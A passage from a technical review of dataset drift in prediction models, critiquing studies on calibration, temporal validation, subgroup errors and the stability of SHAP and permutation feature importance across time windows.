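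Liberski and colleagues use calibration to distinguish level drift from structural drift. A non-zero intercept with a slope near 1 indicates level drift, and a slope far from 1 indicates structural drift. The thirst model's slope was 0.58, so by this rule it had more than level drift. But the slope could also be that low if every feature had lost predictive strength in the same proportion, in which case the developer could rescale the log-odds without refitting each coefficient. The Nanjing team did not test a recalibrated version. Doing so would have required another set of later patients.

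A slope near 1 is harder to interpret because it summarizes the whole model in one number. If cardiac arrest becomes a stronger predictor of death and infection a weaker one, predictions will be too low for some patients and too high for others, but the slope may hardly change.

Liberski and colleagues' own data show how this can happen. They studied 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units, nearly all in the Silesian region of Poland, between 2010 and 2020. About 43% of the patients died in the unit. The registry kept the same definitions throughout, which removes one common source of apparent drift. They divided the admissions by date into five periods of equal size and tested whether the association between death and each of 48 characteristics differed between periods.

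The association with death changed over time for 22 of the 48 factors. The odds of death for patients admitted after a cardiac arrest were 2.58 times those of other patients in the first period and 4.00 times in the last. For cancer, this odds ratio fell from 0.96 to 0.46. For high blood pressure, it rose from 0.85 to 1.12, so the condition was associated with lower odds of death in the first period and slightly higher odds in the last.

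Much of the change came from a shift in which patients were in the data. The share of patients with recorded high blood pressure rose from 37.5% to 61.1%, so the diagnosis no longer identified the same kind of patient. The number of units contributing data fell from 29 to 15, while a regional cancer unit contributed more. Once the researchers adjusted for the unit, the change for cancer was no longer significant. Only six of the 22 associations still differed between periods both when the researchers adjusted for the unit and when they adjusted for the other recorded characteristics.

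A model that combined 37 of the characteristics was more stable than the characteristics were individually. The team trained it on all the data up to the end of one period and tested it on the next, repeating this four times. The AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.80, and the calibration slope between 0.99 and 1.19. In the last period, the calibration intercept was −0.20, and the model predicted a death rate of 44.4%, compared with an actual rate of 40.5%. Multiplying every patient's predicted odds of death by 0.82 would correct the average prediction. The researchers conclude that the model had level drift, and that changes in its coefficients partly cancelled each other out.

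This supports regular checks of the intercept, but only weakly supports their further suggestion that the model would not need refitting over ten years. They refitted it before every test, so no test followed one model for a decade. In the combined model, 15 of the 37 associations still differed significantly between periods. The team could have measured how much these differences reduced accuracy by comparing the older model with one fitted to the last period, using the same patients.

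The size of the level drift also depends on how one outcome code is interpreted. In the last period, 756 patients had a code whose meaning nobody could confirm. The researchers reasonably counted them as survivors because other fields described them as discharged and improved. Excluding these patients would raise the last period's death rate to 47.6%, and mortality would appear to have risen rather than fallen.

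### Ten years with the same cardiovascular models

Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, used the records of 1.1 million patients in England to test how well fixed models predicted whether a patient would develop heart failure, stroke or coronary heart disease within five years. The models were three established risk scores, three random forests (which average many decision trees) and a neural network called BEHRT, which reads a patient's medical history in order. They trained every model on patients whose follow-up began by 2000, then tested it separately on those whose follow-up began in each year from 2000 to 2010. They left average precision out of these comparisons because it changes with the event rate.

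Every model's AUROC fell as the gap between training and testing grew, and it fell more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary heart disease. The random forests and BEHRT lost more than the established scores, although BEHRT remained the most accurate. Calibration also worsened, most of all for heart failure, the only one of the three conditions whose incidence changed substantially. Most features had changed little, so the researchers suggest that concept shift caused much of the loss in AUROC. This inference by elimination has the same weakness as the comparison in Nanjing, because the researchers here also checked the features one at a time.

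Li and colleagues then refitted the models every year. The AUROC now varied by less than 2% between test years, but calibration barely improved. They say that updating a model can correct for a changed relation between features and outcome, but not for a changed event rate. This is too strong as a general rule, because a model fitted to recent data also learns the recent event rate. In this experiment, however, the researchers had to leave a five-year gap for outcomes to become known, so even the newest model had learned an old event rate.

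The event rates may be partly an artefact of how patients were selected. The team excluded patients who left the records within five years without having the event, which removed about two-thirds of those otherwise eligible, but kept patients who had the event, however short their follow-up. If people became more or less likely to change doctors over the decade, the measured event rate would have changed even if the true risk had not.

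### Errors by group

A model can keep the same overall error rates while getting worse for some groups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for such changes in 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained random forests on 2013 operations to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They measured errors by race and sex in each quarter from 2014 to 2023, with bootstrap confidence intervals.

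In the 2013 test data, the readmission model's sensitivity was already 14 points lower for women than for men (95% interval 7 to 22), while its specificity was 11 points higher. Some difference of this kind is expected when one threshold is applied to two groups with different event rates, and women were readmitted less often. For deaths, the interval for the gap in sensitivity ran from 23 points higher for men to 22 points higher for women. Women made up under 8% of the operations in 2013 and about 1% of patients died. Even in a dataset this large, the test data therefore probably contained fewer than 30 women who died, which is too few to estimate the gap precisely.

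Over the next ten years, some gaps between groups changed, both in the original models and in copies that the researchers recalibrated whenever overall calibration worsened. Recalibration closed some of the gaps that had opened but widened others. This can happen because the researchers based the corrections on the whole population. If readmissions fall among men but not among women, lowering everyone's predicted risk will improve the predictions for men, who make up about 90% of the patients, but make those for women too low. A developer should therefore repeat the group profile after every update, even one that changes only the intercept.

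### Finding groups without naming them first

Race and sex are obvious groups to check, but an old model may fail for a group that nobody thought to list. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) describes a method that finds groups automatically and follows the model's performance in each. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, search for groups in which last year's model does worse than this year's. Their procedure has six steps:

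1. Train one model on last year's records and another on this year's.
2. Apply both to this year's records. Label a record 1 if the newer model's prediction is closer to the actual outcome, and 0 otherwise.
3. Train a decision tree to predict this label from the features and the outcome. The records that it classifies as 1 form the suspect group.
4. Check the group on validation data. It must be neither tiny nor more than 75% of the records, and there must be at least 25 patients with the outcome, and 25 without it, both inside and outside the group. The newer model must be significantly better inside the group but not outside it.
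5. Compare the AUROCs of the two models within the group on test patients who played no part in the earlier steps. To get a p-value, swap the two models' predictions for a random selection of patients, repeat this 2,000 times, and count how often the gap exceeds the observed one. All of a patient's records must be swapped together, because they resemble one another.
6. After repeating the procedure for every outcome and year, correct for multiple testing and discard any AUROC gap of 0.01 or less.

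To test the whole population, the researchers skip the search for a group and compare two entries in the same column of a drift matrix.

They applied the method to insurance claims from more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Logistic regressions predicted whether each of 242 outcomes, such as a new diagnosis, an abnormal laboratory result or a colonoscopy, would occur in the following three months. Testing each outcome in several years gave 1,010 comparisons. The older model was significantly worse across the whole population in 98 of them (9.7%), and 62 of those were in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

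Tracking only the older model's AUROC would have led to different conclusions than comparing it with a newer model. A test for a fall in AUROC from one year to the next flagged 72 comparisons, but in 35 of these the newer model was not significantly better, so an out-of-date model was probably not the cause. The test also missed 61 of the 98 comparisons in which the newer model was significantly better. For example, the 2019 colonoscopy model had a higher AUROC in 2020 than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data had an even higher AUROC in 2020.

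Some of the changes were easy to locate. Hospital consultations fell from 0.52% to 0.35% of records in 2019, and from 7.5% to 1.8% among patients with congestive heart failure. In 2018, many laboratories adopted a new formula for estimating kidney function, so low results appeared under a different code. When Ji and colleagues merged the six codes for the test into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models performed equally well.

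The search for groups found at least one affected group in 93.0% of the comparisons, a much more dramatic result. This probably overstates the problem, because the decision tree uses the outcome to define the groups. Suppose that the older model gives everyone a 10% risk, while the newer one gives smokers 12% and non-smokers 8%, and that smoking has no bearing on the outcome. The newer model's predictions are closer to the actual outcome for smokers who have it and non-smokers who do not. If the tree puts exactly those people in the group, the newer model will rank them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, while the older model scores 0.5. The same would happen with new patients, so testing on separate data does not remove the advantage.

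Once the outcome is known, the label depends only on which model gives the higher prediction. That may be why the trees predicted it so well, with an average AUROC of 0.96 for five common diagnoses. Ji and colleagues checked one outcome for noise and found that two models trained on different patients from the same year disagreed less than models from successive years, which suggests that some of the difference between years was real. But to learn how often the search finds a group when nothing has changed, they would need to run the whole procedure on many pairs of same-year models.

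They included the outcome because a model's errors can depend on it. If doctors start screening for a cancer at 45 instead of 50, the older model will mainly fail people aged 45 to 50 who turn out to have cancer. But a hospital cannot identify that group when it makes a prediction. A tree restricted to the features would look for groups the hospital could identify, such as everyone aged 45 to 50.

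*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) defines groups by features alone. Before testing, an expert sets the smallest group size worth considering and the largest acceptable rise in average error. The paper's method, SHIFT, then tests whether average error rose by more than that limit in any group of at least that size. It runs separate tests for changes in the features and for changes in the outcome given the features. Each test covers all the groups at once and needs less data than finding the exact boundaries of an affected group. A positive result shows that such a group exists, and a set of simple rules then describes it approximately.

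### Testing many windows and groups

An error profile with six measures for eight groups over 40 quarters contains 1,920 figures. If a developer tested each one for a change at the 5% level, about 96 would appear significant even if nothing had changed.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For the 48 characteristics in the Silesian registry, each p-value would have to be below about 0.001. Liberski and colleagues and Ji and colleagues instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among all the findings. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

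p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × 0.05

The correction then accepts the associations with the k smallest p-values. In the registry, 24 associations had p-values below 0.05, and 22 remained significant after the correction. The cutoff for the 22nd was about 0.023.

The developer also has to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. Liberski and colleagues repeated their analysis with four ways of representing time, corrected each set of 48 tests separately, and counted how many of the four each association passed. Eleven associations passed all four. Requiring all four is stricter than choosing whichever version gives the most findings.

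Testing for a trend across all the windows, instead of comparing them one by one, greatly reduces the number of tests. Davis and colleagues did this for their group gaps. They described the study as exploratory and did not correct for multiple testing, but they used a significance threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.05. A trend test can miss changes that reverse. In the Silesian registry, 21 of the 22 changing associations did not move steadily in one direction, and a test for a straight-line trend found only 14 changes among the 48 characteristics.

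None of these corrections can fix a biased search. If a method of finding groups favours the newer model, it will produce small p-values for many outcomes, and these will pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It is safer to choose a few groups in advance and treat any others the search finds as suggestions. The developer can write down a suggested group's definition, using only features known at prediction time, and test it once on the next window.

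## How to compare feature importance between periods

Feature importance measures how much a model's predictions depend on each feature, whereas an error profile shows which errors have become more common. Feature importance has several definitions, which respond to different kinds of change, so a developer has to choose one that can detect the change of interest. The comparison also depends on whether the figures describe a single fixed model or a new model for each window.

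### SHAP values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP values as a way to divide a single prediction among its features. The calculation starts from the average prediction and reveals a patient's features one at a time, noting how far the prediction moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which features are already known, so the calculation averages over every possible order. For feature j in a set of d features, this gives the Shapley formula:

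φ_j = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], summed over every set S of features that excludes j

Here v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j.

Suppose a model uses only age and breathing rate, and its average prediction is a 30% chance of admission. For one patient, it predicts 40% from age alone, 35% from breathing rate alone, and 65% from both. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 20 points. Breathing rate adds 5 or 25, so its SHAP value is 15. Together they account for the whole difference of 35 points between this patient and the average. This property is called additivity, and it holds for every case:

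prediction = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

The number of sets doubles with each extra feature. In a model with 43 features, each SHAP value involves more than four trillion sets, so developers use shortcuts. *midr* (2025), on a software package for interpreting models, mentions two: Kernel SHAP, which approximates the values for any model, and Tree SHAP, which is designed for decision trees.

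A linear model needs no shortcut. If its features are independent, the SHAP value is a_j(x_j − mean_j), as *Explanation Shift* (2023) notes, where a_j is the feature's coefficient and x_j is its value for the patient. Here is an invented admission model that predicts log-odds, applied to an 80-year-old who arrives by ambulance:

| Feature | Coefficient | Patient | Average | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
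| Age in years | 0.03 | 80 | 50 | 0.90 |
| Breaths per minute | 0.15 | 24 | 18 | 0.90 |
| Ambulance (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 1.20 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.84 |

If the average log-odds are −1.20, this patient's are −1.20 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.84 = 1.44, which is an 81% chance of admission.

The averages have to come from some reference group of patients. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that simpler formulas leave this choice implicit. For example, multiplying the coefficient by the patient's age compares the patient with someone aged zero. The developer should use the same reference group for every window. If the average age rises from 50 to 60 and the developer updates the reference, the SHAP value for an 80-year-old's age falls from 0.90 to 0.60, although neither the patient nor the model has changed. If every patient is ten years older than before, updating the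 reference hides the change completely, because the SHAP values for age stay the same.

### Importance across a whole window

To summarise a window, most studies average the absolute SHAP values over its n cases, a definition that *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) also uses:

mean absolute SHAP of feature j = (1/n) × Σ |φ_ij|, summed over cases i

Without the absolute values, positive and negative contributions would cancel out. In a linear model, this importance is the size of the coefficient multiplied by the feature's average distance from the reference mean. If breathing rates are on average 2 breaths from the mean, their importance in the invented model is 0.15 × 2 = 0.30. If an epidemic increases the average distance to 4, the importance doubles to 0.60, even though the coefficient is still 0.15.

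Duckworth and colleagues used a normalised version in Southampton. For each patient, they divided every feature's absolute SHAP value by the sum for all features, then averaged these shares over a week. They did this because SHAP values grew larger overall when the admission rate rose. For a fixed model, this happens only if the predictions move further from the average, because SHAP values are calculated without using the outcomes.

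Normalising can lower one feature's share just because another feature's contribution has risen. If age, ambulance arrival and breathing rate have absolute SHAP values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, their shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. If the value for breathing rate rises to 1.2, the shares become 20%, 20% and 60%. Age's share has halved, although its contribution to the prediction is unchanged. Normalising also gives equal weight to every patient, including those whose predictions barely differ from the average. Reporting both normalised and unnormalised values shows whether a feature's contribution has changed or only its share.

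Permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature. The developer shuffles that feature's values among the cases in a window, which breaks its link with the outcome, and scores the model again:

permutation importance of feature j = error after shuffling j − error before shuffling

With AUROC or accuracy, a feature's importance is the fall in the score after its values are shuffled. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) describes averaging over repeated shuffles to reduce randomness. However, *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) found that the choice of cases added more variance than the shuffling did, so extra shuffles cannot make up for a small window.

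Shuffling can also create cases that never occur, such as a 90-year-old in labour. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) warns that a model may not be reliable on such inputs. If two features become more closely related over time, shuffling one of them will produce more of these cases, and that feature's importance may change for that reason alone.

### Fixed and refitted models

Unlike permutation importance, SHAP values of predictions do not use outcomes. A fixed model therefore gives the same patients the same SHAP values whatever happens to them afterwards, so pure concept shift leaves the SHAP values unchanged.

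In this invented example, a logistic regression has one feature, arrival by ambulance, which applies to 40% of patients in both spring and autumn. The developer fits the model in spring. By autumn, doctors admit fewer of the patients who come by ambulance.

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Admission rate, ambulance patients | 80% | 50% |
| Admission rate, other patients | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy of the fixed model | 86% | 74% |
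| Accuracy after shuffling | 52% | 55% |
| Permutation importance, fixed model | 34 points | 19 points |
| Mean absolute SHAP, fixed model | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, refitted model | 1.72 | 1.05 |

The fixed model still predicts an 80% chance of admission for everyone who arrives by ambulance, so its SHAP values stay the same while its accuracy falls by 12 points. Permutation importance falls because arrival by ambulance now predicts admission less well. The feature's SHAP importance also falls in a model refitted in autumn, because its coefficient is smaller.

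*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) acknowledges that concept shift cannot be detected without new outcomes, then shows how to detect it with them. In its example, two features, x₁ and x₂, keep the same distributions while the outcome changes from x₁²x₂ to x₁x₂², plus random noise. Tests on the features find no change, but refitting the model to the new outcome reveals the shift, because the refitted model's SHAP values differ from those of the model fitted to the old outcome.

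Importance in refitted models can be harder to interpret, because the patients may change along with the relation between features and outcome. In the linear model, suppose the coefficient for breathing rate falls from 0.15 to 0.10 between two years, while patients' average distance from the same reference mean rises from 2 breaths to 3. Calculating the importance for both models on both sets of patients separates the two changes:

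| | 2022 patients | 2023 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 model | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2023 model | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Each row shows how the new patients change the feature's importance when the model stays the same, and each column shows how refitting changes it when the patients stay the same. A developer who explained each model only on its own year's patients would find an importance of 0.30 both times and conclude that nothing had changed.

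Refitting can also change importance when neither the patient population nor the relation has changed. A new sample of patients gives slightly different coefficients or trees, and correlated features can swap ranks. If two features are exact copies of each other, a linear model could give them coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5 in one refit and 0.5 and 1.5 in the next. Every prediction would be the same, but the features' order of importance would reverse.

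The problem is common in real data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) tested 50 models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. With Tree SHAP, the order was unstable for 180 of the pairs (41%), and with two other measures of importance it was unstable for more than 90%. Because SHAP values are additive, the developer can partly solve the problem by adding up the values of closely related features for each patient before taking absolute values. The two copies always have a combined coefficient of 2, so their joint importance is the same in both refits.

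### A fixed model in a Southampton emergency department

Duckworth and colleagues analysed 82,402 emergency attendances from April 2019 to April 2020. They trained a model on the first 40,309 and tested it on two later groups: 37,367 attendances up to the national lockdown of 23 March 2020 and 4,726 after it. After lockdown, the model raised more false alarms and its AUROC fell by 0.03 (95% intervals 0.852 to 0.859 before lockdown and 0.814 to 0.837 after).

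The researchers calculated each feature's average normalised SHAP value for every week. Besides breathing rate and means of arrival, the largest increase around the start of the pandemic was for the "triage discriminator", a field that adds detail to the patient's complaint. The largest decreases were for the complaint recorded at registration, the complaint recorded at triage, and the number of existing illnesses.

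Because the model was fixed, these shifts in importance came from changes in the patients and their records. Fewer people walked in with minor injuries, so a larger share arrived by ambulance. Staff recorded breathing rate and other vital signs for more patients. The hospital's software had no category for Covid at first, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and put specific signs, such as low oxygen, in the discriminator field. The importance of breathing rate and the discriminator fell back after the start of April, but means of arrival stayed more important than before the pandemic.

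Breathing rate also became more important in December 2019. The researchers suggest that this reflected the flu season, and that a hospital could use such rises as an early sign of respiratory disease. The data cover only one winter, so it is unclear whether the rise recurs every year.

Duckworth and colleagues also propose using changes in SHAP values to trigger retraining before performance falls. In early March, feature importance had shifted but the weekly AUROC had not measurably dropped. However, the weekly AUROC was probably too imprecise to show which changed first. Its margin of error, scaled up from the intervals for the two test groups, was roughly ±0.02 in a normal week and ±0.03 in a week of lockdown, when attendances had almost halved, while the eventual fall was only 0.03. An average SHAP share can usually be estimated more precisely from the same number of patients, so a change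 in it may become visible earlier even if both changes happen at once.

The paper also argues that if performance falls while normalised SHAP values stay the same, the cause must be concept drift. This would follow if the feature distribution had stayed the same, but stable average SHAP values do not guarantee that. In the linear model above, with a reference age of 50, replacing 80-year-olds with 20-year-olds would leave the importance of age unchanged, because both ages are 30 years from the reference age. The researchers list their inability to formally detect concept drift as a limitation.

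### Refitted models in UK cardiac surgery

Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim about feature importance and performance in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*. They studied 227,087 heart operations in the United Kingdom, with an in-hospital death rate of 2.76%. They trained five types of model on 157,196 operations from 2012 to 2016, then applied them unchanged to 69,891 from January 2017 to March 2019. Based on a trend line, the AUROC of the best overall model, which used XGBoost, was 0.843 at the start and fell by about 0.0007 a month.

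The importance figures come from different models. For each of the 27 months in the test period, the researchers ran a new five-fold cross-validation, which divides the month's operations into five parts and fits five models, each to four of the parts. They averaged the mean absolute SHAP values across the five folds. Each model used 18 features and was trained on only about 2,100 operations, including perhaps 57 deaths. Any two of the five training sets shared three-quarters of their operations, so the spread between folds understates how much the importance would vary with new patients.

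Dong and colleagues concluded that sharp changes in feature importance "mirrored" falls in performance in late 2017, mid-2018 and early 2019. They judged this by comparing lines on plots, without calculating how closely importance and performance moved together. In the first two periods, the importance of age and of the operation's urgency fell. In the third, the importance of the extent of surgery rose. If either a rise or a fall in any of several features counts as a match, matches are easy to find. The timing also differed in 2018, when performance fell from June to July but the sharp change in patients' ages came from July to August.

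The two series could also move together by chance, because both are calculated from the same month's patients. If several low-risk patients happen to die in one month, the fixed model's score falls, and the small models fitted to that month may give less weight to age and urgency. Both lines would then dip without any lasting change in surgery or patients.

The significance tests add to the problem. The study's main measure was the geometric mean of five scores: AUROC, F1, net benefit (the value of acting on the predictions), and reversed versions of the expected calibration error and the Brier score. The researchers calculated this measure on 1,000 resamples of the test data. For XGBoost, the 1,000 values averaged 0.728 with a standard deviation of 0.005, which implies a 95% interval of about 0.718 to 0.738.

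The paper instead reports an interval of 0.728 to 0.729. This matches the result of dividing the standard deviation by √1000, which gives the precision of the average over resamples. A researcher could narrow that interval by resampling more often, without adding any patients. The team also ran significance tests that treated the resampled values as independent observations. In these tests, XGBoost was better than a random forest by 0.0009, with a p-value of 0.0004. A standard test of the two models' AUROCs, 0.834 and 0.835, found no significant difference.

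The evidence for drift is similarly overstated. The combined measure for XGBoost fell by 0.029 between the first three months of 2017 and the same months of 2019, with a reported p-value below 0.0001. But each of these windows has about one-ninth of the test patients, so its standard error should be about three times that of the full test set, or 0.015. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.021, and a fall of 0.029 is within the usual 95% margin of ±0.042. The standard error for a single month is about 0.026, larger than the entire decline along the 27-month trend line (0.019). Many of the monthly dips that the changes in importance supposedly mirrored may therefore have been noise.

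The paper's reviewers raised some of these issues. *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews* (Dong, 2024) reproduces comments from Juntong Zeng, who expected each score to be a single value with an interval and did not understand what its "distribution" meant. Zeng also questioned the combined measure and asked whether such small declines mattered in practice. Dong replied by extending the trend in net benefit to 2030, and judged the projected loss clinically insignificant for XGBoost but significant for a neural network. This projection extrapolates 27 months of data over more than a decade.

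A fairer test would split each month's patients at random, using one half to measure the fixed model's performance and the other to fit the models that measure feature importance. Chance events in one half then couldn't affect the other. With 26 month-to-month changes, the correlation between a feature's importance and performance would have to reach about 0.39 to be significant at the 5% level, and higher if the researchers tested several features.

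### Measuring the difference between two rankings

Studies often compare the order of the features instead of their importance values. This makes it possible to compare models whose SHAP values are on different scales. Suppose six features have these ranks in two windows:

| Feature | First window | Second window |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 2 |
| Means of arrival | 2 | 1 |
| Urgency category | 3 | 4 |
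| Presenting complaint | 4 | 5 |
| Breathing rate | 5 | 3 |
| Previous visits | 6 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation is based on how far each feature moves. With n features, and writing D for the difference between a feature's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 ΣD² / [n(n² − 1)]

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

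Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is the share of feature pairs in the same order in both windows minus the share in the opposite order. Three of the 15 pairs change order here, so τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) uses only the share of pairs in the same order, which is easier to interpret. It is 80% in this example and equals (1 + τ)/2 when there are no ties.

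Top-k overlap considers only the k most important features in each list. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defines it as the number of features in both top-k lists, divided by k. The two top-three lists above share two features, so their overlap is 2/3, or 0.67. Some studies report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists and gives 2/4, or 0.50, for the same lists.

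A correlation over all the features can be high even when the most important ones have changed rank, and it can be low merely because features the model hardly uses have changed order. None of these measures accounts for the size of the importances. Two features with importances of 0.101 and 0.100 can swap ranks after a trivial change, while doubling every importance leaves the ranking the same.

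Feature rankings can also remain similar when the data change substantially. In *CredWise* (2026), a study of credit risk, the SHAP rankings for 2017 and 2018 had a Spearman correlation of 0.996 and the same top five features, even though the distribution of the share of available credit borrowers were using had shifted considerably since the training period. Such a high correlation is unsurprising if the same model scored both years, because only differences in the borrowers' data could change the ranking.

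For a longer series, Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral (2026), in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, propose a Temporal Consistency Index between 0 and 1. It predicts a feature's summary SHAP value in each window from the earlier windows, allowing for a trend. Dividing the prediction error by the typical spread of the series gives r, and the index is

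1 − average of r² / (c² + r²)

where the constant c determines how large an error must be to lower the index substantially. The index detects erratic movement, so a feature whose importance doubles at a steady pace can still score well. Because r is relative to each series' own spread, tiny fluctuations in an unimportant feature can also score as badly as large ones in an important feature. In a simulation with recurring changes in the features, two fixed models kept an AUROC of at least 0.93 in all nine test windows while some of their SHAP values moved sharply.

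### Monthly models of Dutch train delays

In *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network*, Bao, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) used Kendall's τ to track changes in feature importance rankings over 72 months, from 2019 to 2024. Each case was a connection between two consecutive stops in one month, and there were about 690 connections a month. The models predicted whether more than 26.3% of the trains on a connection would be late or cancelled. The researchers trained a new XGBoost model every month on at most about 70% of the connections, and compared each model's SHAP feature ranking with the next month's.

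They did this for all 43 features together and for four groups separately. Operational features include distance and the mix of train types, network features describe the layout of the lines, and traffic features describe the recent volume of trains. The table gives the average τ across 71 month-to-month comparisons, how often a test found that a feature's distribution had changed, and balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity (guessing scores 0.5).

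| Features | Number | Average τ | Pairs in same order | Distribution changed | Accuracy, same month | Accuracy, later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 9 | 0.83 | 92% | 3% | 0.592 | 0.541 |
| Network | 13 | 0.54 | 77% | 7% | 0.584 | 0.556 |
| Weather | 14 | 0.45 | 72% | 85% | 0.573 | 0.501 |
| Traffic | 7 | 0.42 | 71% | 1% | 0.606 | 0.570 |
| All | 43 | 0.48 | 74% | – | 0.634 | 0.565 |

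Bao and colleagues emphasise the weather features, whose distribution changed almost every month. Their importance ranking was unstable, and models that used only these features did no better than guessing in later months. One reason may be that the weather in any one month varies little across a country as small as the Netherlands. Soil temperature, for instance, was nearly the same everywhere in a given month but very different between seasons, so a model trained in January had no examples of July temperatures.

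The traffic features do not fit this explanation, because their distributions hardly ever changed but their ranking was the least stable of all. They are also closely related, because each station has one feature for incoming traffic, one for outgoing traffic, and a third that is the sum of the two. The models could easily have switched between them from month to month without any change in the railway.

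The researchers attribute much of the instability in the traffic ranking to noise, because only 12 of the 71 correlations were statistically significant. But this count depends heavily on the number of features. With seven features, τ must reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and with 43 it needs to reach only about 0.21. The test also shows only whether two rankings are related at all. Rankings from two months can be significantly related and still differ far more than rankings from two models of the same month.

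Operational features had by far the steadiest importance ranking in this study, but accuracy with them fell by 0.051 in later months, compared with 0.028 for network features and 0.036 for traffic features. Stable importance therefore did not mean stable accuracy here, though four feature groups are too few to establish a general pattern.

The models were also weak. Predicting that each connection would have the same label as in the previous month gave a balanced accuracy of 0.808 over 60 months. That forecast had an advantage because it always used the latest month, while some of the scores for later months came from models trained years earlier. Still, the SHAP rankings describe models that missed much of what was predictable about delays, so they may be of little use for explaining why trains were late.

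### A noise baseline from repeated refits

The railway study trained one model per month for each set of features, so it cannot show how much of the variation in τ came from refitting alone. A developer can measure this by fitting several models to the same window and comparing their rankings. Two windows differ meaningfully only if their rankings differ by more than the rankings from repeated fits to the same window.

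The baseline correlation can be well below 1. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) refitted models with 20 random seeds and compared all 190 pairs. Across 47 features, the average Spearman correlation was between 0.76 and 0.79 for two kinds of tree ensemble and 0.917 for a linear model. A correlation of 0.78 between two years would therefore not be evidence of drift for such an ensemble, but it would be a reason to suspect drift for the linear model.

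The ensembles were much steadier at the top of the ranking, where their top five features had average Jaccard indices of 0.80 and 0.76, compared with 0.38 for a small neural network. The low correlations came largely from features with almost no importance, whose order was close to random. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found a slightly different pattern in 100 refitted models of credit card default, where the most and least important features kept their ranks while those in the middle moved around.

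In other settings, refitting makes little difference. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) studied models that predict whether students will answer questions correctly. On one dataset, every refit produced the same top five features. On another, two refits occasionally differed by one feature in the top five, which lowers the Jaccard index for that pair to 0.67. A developer therefore has to measure the baseline for each model and dataset instead of using a threshold from another study.

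Changing only the random seed captures the randomness of the training algorithm but leaves out the chance selection of patients. Resampling patients with replacement captures some of it, but the samples overlap, so the models resemble one another too closely. Dividing each window's patients into two separate halves avoids this problem:

1. Split the patients in each window at random into halves of equal size across windows, keeping each patient's records together.
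2. Fit a model to each half with the same settings, and calculate SHAP values for one common set of other patients.
3. Compare the rankings from the two halves of the same window, and then the rankings from halves of different windows.
4. Repeat with new random splits and average the results.

Suppose the average rank correlation of feature importances is 0.80 between halves of 2022 and 0.78 between halves of 2023. If it is 0.77 between a half of 2022 and a half of 2023, refitting noise accounts for nearly all the difference in rankings. If it is 0.55, the relation between features and outcome has probably changed, or the models have learned from a different mix of patients. To get a p-value, the developer can shuffle the year labels among the patients, repeat the whole procedure many times, and count how often the gap is at least as large as the one observed.

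The importance of a single feature also needs an interval that includes refitting. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* distinguishes between the importance in one fixed model and the average importance over models fitted to different samples. An interval for the fixed model is too narrow for conclusions about the process that generated the data. *xplainfi* (2026), on a package for the R programming language, describes software that refits the model on each resample and can apply the Nadeau–Bengio correction for overlapping training sets. If the importance has variance s² across k refits, the corrected variance of its average is

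(1/k + n_test/n_train) × s²

With 20 refits, each using 80% of the cases for training and 20% for testing, the factor is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30. Ignoring the overlap would give a factor of 0.05 and a standard error less than half as large. The correction is approximate, but without it, adding refits would make the results look more precise than they are, as with the cardiac study's resampled scores.

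In a small window, a feature's importance may also be indistinguishable from zero. One way to check, described in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), is to shuffle the outcomes, refit the model, and record how much importance each feature receives when it has no real relation to the outcome. If a feature's importance doesn't exceed this level in either window, there is no reason to interpret a change in its rank.

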